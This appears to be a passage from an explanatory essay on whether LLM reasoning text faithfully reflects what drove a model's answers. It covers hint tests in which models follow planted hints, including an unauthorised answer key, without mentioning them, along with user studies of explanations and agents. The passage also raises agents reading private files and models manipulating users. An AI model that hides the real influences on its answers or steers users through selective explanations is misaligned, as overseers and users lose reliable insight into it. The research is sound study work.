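The clinic later adds a chatbot. When the doctor asks it the same question, it replies that the answer depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues made up this conversation. The reply might be accurate, since a model's inputs can interact, as the second bedroom and second bathroom did in the apartment example. But the doctor can't tell from the reply alone, and would have to enter the same patient with normal troponin, preferably several times, to see whether the recommendation changed.

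### Adding a hint that changes the answer

Researchers test reasoning text in a similar way, by changing one thing and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to questions, for example by attributing an answer to an expert, and found that these changed LLMs' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It works as follows:

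1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Suppose it picks B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random. The hint might be that a Stanford professor in the subject thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model now picks C. If it stays with B or switches to D, the hint did not have the intended effect.
4. Check whether the reasoning text shows the model relying on the hint. If it argues for C purely from chemistry and never brings in the professor, count it as unfaithful.

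The hint is the only difference between the two questions, and Young used settings that remove most of the randomness from the models' answers, so the hint very probably caused the change. In the terms Kulesza and colleagues used for the music recommender, reasoning that leaves out the professor is incomplete. If it presents a chemical argument that had no effect on the answer, it is also unsound.

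A team at Anthropic published the best-known results for reasoning models in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

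The newer models Young tested did better. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that included one. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to their size. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

| What the hint gives as the source of the wrong answer | Cases where the reasoning openly relied on it |
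|---|---|
| The model's own choice in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints mentioned least in the reasoning are the ones most like ordinary conversation. Suppose a doctor describes a patient, adds that it looks like pneumonia, and asks a chatbot for a diagnosis. The chatbot answers "pneumonia" and gives only medical reasons. If the doctor's remark swayed the answer, the doctor may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for an independent one.

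The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that the figures differ because Young's hints were more explicit, the definition of mentioning a hint was broader, and the model may have been updated. Young also graded the cases by a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other LLMs. This raised the overall figure to 82.6% and moved one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from seventh place to first. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion only to dismiss it would pass a keyword search, so the stricter judge probably gives the better estimate.

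Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher comparison based only on keywords, the reasoning text mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer text in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this difference as models suppressing the information, but the models only had to select one option, so many answers may have been too short to include reasons.

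A model can also pass this test without being faithful in general. Researchers know what to look for because they planted the hint, but in everyday use nobody knows in advance which detail of a long conversation will influence the answer.

### Does more reasoning make it more faithful?

Users can often choose how much a model reasons before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how this choice matters when a prompt contains a cue about which answer somebody prefers. When the cue came explicitly from the user, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stated that it was following the cue 15% of the time at low effort, 60% at medium and 82% at high. But the model followed the cue about as often at every level. If it did so in 40 out of 100 conversations at each level, the user would get no indication of this in 34 conversations at low effort and about seven at high effort.

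This effect was much weaker or absent in several other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Longer reasoning also gives the judge more text in which to find a mention. Across Young's 12 models, reasoning length predicted the score poorly. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest reasoning and the second-highest score, while the model with the longest reasoning ranked tenth on score.

Asking a model to justify itself more thoroughly may not help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. When the prompt also told it to explain why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that were necessary for the answer only rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. A user would have had more to read, including assurances that each step mattered when most did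 not.

Reasoning text can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school mathematics problems on which a program can check every step. For models trained on flawless solutions, valid reasoning and correct answers nearly always occurred together on familiar kinds of problem. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, so a reader who rejected every answer with a faulty step would have rejected these correct answers too.

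The researchers also trained models on solutions with some of the words shuffled. These models were nearly as accurate as the others, although none of their reasoning passed the check. Reasoning text can therefore be useful to a model for reasons a reader would not guess. But the researchers deliberately trained these models on garbled text, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

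Better evidence about what influenced an answer may come from inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin use probes, small programs that make predictions from a model's internal state, to predict whether the model will use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning were as accurate as another LLM that had read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than that LLM. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate the model's internal computation into words as it generates each part of its reasoning, and use these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Ordinary users can't look inside a commercial model, but the company running it could use such methods to warn them.

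### What readers get from an explanation

Even a faithful explanation is worth reading only if it improves the reader's judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely an LLM's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or to trivia questions. The LLM wrote each explanation after choosing its answer.

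With the LLMs' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the answer with the higher LLM-assigned probability would have been correct 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

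In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Each participant saw only a sentence about certainty for some questions, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and a similar sentence with a short or long explanation for others. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. On the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the sentence about certainty.

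That sentence could still be useful, though. People's confidence rose as its wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the LLM's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful did not give them a better one.

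The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated, and most participants knew little about the subject matter. An expert might have found mistakes that these readers missed in the long explanations. Still, the study shows that people may treat length as a sign of quality when they can't judge the content.

Reasoning text gives readers more to examine, but they may misunderstand how it works. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) measured which steps in a piece of reasoning influenced later steps, and asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most people agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time. People read the text as a story in which each step leads naturally to the next, which was not how the model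 used it.

This result matters most to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour or find out why it went wrong. Someone checking a proof can ignore what caused the model to write each line and check whether the line follows from the previous ones. Displayed reasoning might therefore help people catch errors even if it gives them a poor mental model of the LLM.

Researchers can test that by showing readers known mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants read reasoning with errors planted in some steps, say which step is wrong, and separately rate how much they would rely on the reasoning. This distinguishes readers who have found the mistake from those who are merely suspicious. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives each person eight science and mathematics problems with an LLM's answers, half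 of them wrong. Some people also see the reasoning text, and others see a summary of it. Anyone who accepts every answer gets four out of eight right, so an explanation that only makes people more trusting can't improve their scores.

### What users of agents know and ask for

Agents act as well as answer, so users need to know what an agent has done and may do next. In 2025, Michelle Brachman and colleagues studied 24 employees of a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to search for information. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study, reports that 17 of them described the chatbot in terms of search and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. Many judged its answers by simple signs such as length, which Steyvers and colleagues had found to be misleading, and they were often highly confident in wrong answers.

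Users wanted to know how the chatbot found its sources and decided which to favour. Sixteen of the 24 users asked for more detail about its logic and reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it already offered. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users recruited for their familiarity with reasoning models said they sometimes or often reviewed reasoning text. Most users are probably less diligent, so an agent's maker can't assume they will notice a warning inside a long explanation.

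People's instructions to an agent also show what they believe about it. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at their own institution to choose a project that would take a few months. Each spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a new human colleague and another 20 writing one for an AI. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the human averaged 175.

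Participants mostly gave the human a goal and some reasons to care about it, but gave the AI detailed lists of what to produce, which sources to use and when to stop and report. One participant planning a home renovation named the city departments the AI should consult, but said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't already know to go there. Another feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose one far too complicated to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

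Participants also expected the AI to "steamroll right ahead", in one participant's words, when something was unclear. That participant therefore asked for a daily report and told the AI to contact him whenever it was uncertain. This instruction works only if the agent can tell when it should be uncertain, and the LLMs in an earlier study all overestimated their chances of succeeding at programming tasks.

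The briefs show what experienced users believed, but no AI carried them out, so the study can't show whether the extra instructions were necessary. The participants were thinking of models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, and newer agents may need less guidance. People who learned to write for the older models may keep spelling everything out, like the people who spoke to Hoefer's calendar in short statements, a habit they had learned from using Siri.

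Some systems show users a plan before starting work so they can correct it. Prompting people to think harder about the plan doesn't always help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people prompted to consider the plan's assumptions judged the AI's response correctly an estimated 33% of the time, compared with 52% for people who got no such prompt.

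Petridis and colleagues suggest a test run instead. Before reviewing hundreds of papers, for example, an agent could carry out the whole task on only a few. The user might then discover that the agent can't access an important library and has been using whatever it could find elsewhere. Petridis and colleagues have not tested the idea, and a short run could miss problems that appear only after hours of work. But the test run would show users what the agent does, which they otherwise have to infer from its plan.

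### The file that Git ignores

The programmer in the example from Sanchez and colleagues thinks a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. Suppose the programmer keeps a database password in a file called .env and lists that file in .gitignore. Git then leaves the file out when the programmer uploads the project. Teammates who download the project never see the password, so the programmer concludes that the file is private.

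The programmer then starts a coding agent in the same folder and asks it to find out why the program can't connect to the database. The agent opens .env to check the settings. It can do this because it has permission to read the files in that folder, and Git doesn't affect that permission. The agent sends the contents of the file, including the password, to the company that runs the LLM, so that the LLM can work on the problem.

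Afterwards the program works and the uploaded project still doesn't contain the password, so nothing the programmer sees contradicts the wrong mental model. As people do with private browsing, the programmer has applied a true rule too widely, by assuming that it limits what other programs can read as well as what Git uploads.

The agent's reasoning text might not prevent this even if it were completely faithful. The agent could write that it will check the configuration next, but the programmer might not realise that this includes the password, or might read the text after the agent had sent the file. If the programmer later asked whether it had opened .env, the agent could answer incorrectly. A log of every file the agent opened would be more reliable if ordinary software kept it, rather than the LLM writing it from memory.

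A sentence at the start would be better still: "This agent can read every file in this folder, including those listed in .gitignore." The programmer can act on that without knowing how an LLM works. The agent's maker could also have it ask permission before opening a file likely to contain passwords, which would protect programmers who had forgotten the sentence. If it asked about every file, though, people would probably start approving requests without reading them.

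### A model that teaches its user

A standard notice can't adapt to what each user already believes. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which an LLM takes the initiative in a conversation, tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user form a better mental model of the LLM.

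If the programmer says the password is safe because .env is in .gitignore, an agent of this kind would recognise the misunderstanding and explain that .gitignore controls Git, not the agent. It could then name a few other files, ask the programmer which ones the agent can read, and go back over any wrong answers. Asking questions gives the agent a better chance of correcting the programmer's theory because it can find out what that theory is. Kempton's interviewees failed to correct their spouses' ideas about thermostats partly because they never found out what theory they were arguing against.

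Kim and colleagues' own examples are more ambitious. In one, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then sets puzzles to teach a strategy that no human has used. To measure learning, they suggest asking the player to identify the strategy in new positions. They propose the same kind of prediction test for people learning how an LLM behaves.

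They also recognise that such teaching would be hard to evaluate, because every conversation is different and the learner's replies are part of the method. A more basic difficulty is that LLMs have little understanding of why they perform well on some tasks and badly on others, so an LLM could teach patiently and adapt to the learner but still explain its own abilities wrongly.

An LLM could also use what it learns about a user to persuade them. To correct a user's mistake, it has to know what they believe and which explanation they will accept, and the same knowledge would help it mislead them. For example, an agent's maker may profit when users give the agent access to more of their files, and could train it to reassure anyone who hesitates. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that similar interventions may be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whose interests they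 serve and what the user understands. It concludes that current frameworks can't reliably separate helpful support from legitimate persuasion or manipulation.

Kim and colleagues respond to a narrower version of this objection, that an LLM might be uncooperative or deliberately deceptive. They accept that agentic interpretability may then be the wrong tool, and that methods which inspect a model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses. But they argue that the most advanced LLMs of 2025 did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so researchers should learn from them while they can. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering parts of the LLM while it explains what is happening. A deceptive LLM would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could measure.

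That might work in a laboratory, but ordinary users can't inspect an LLM's internals. The reply also doesn't cover an LLM that misleads users without stating anything false, by teaching them only about the tasks it does well. Prediction tests offer some protection against this, as long as somebody other than the LLM chooses the questions and checks the answers against what the LLM does. If the agent had convinced a programmer that it was careful with private files, the programmer would still get the question about .env wrong.
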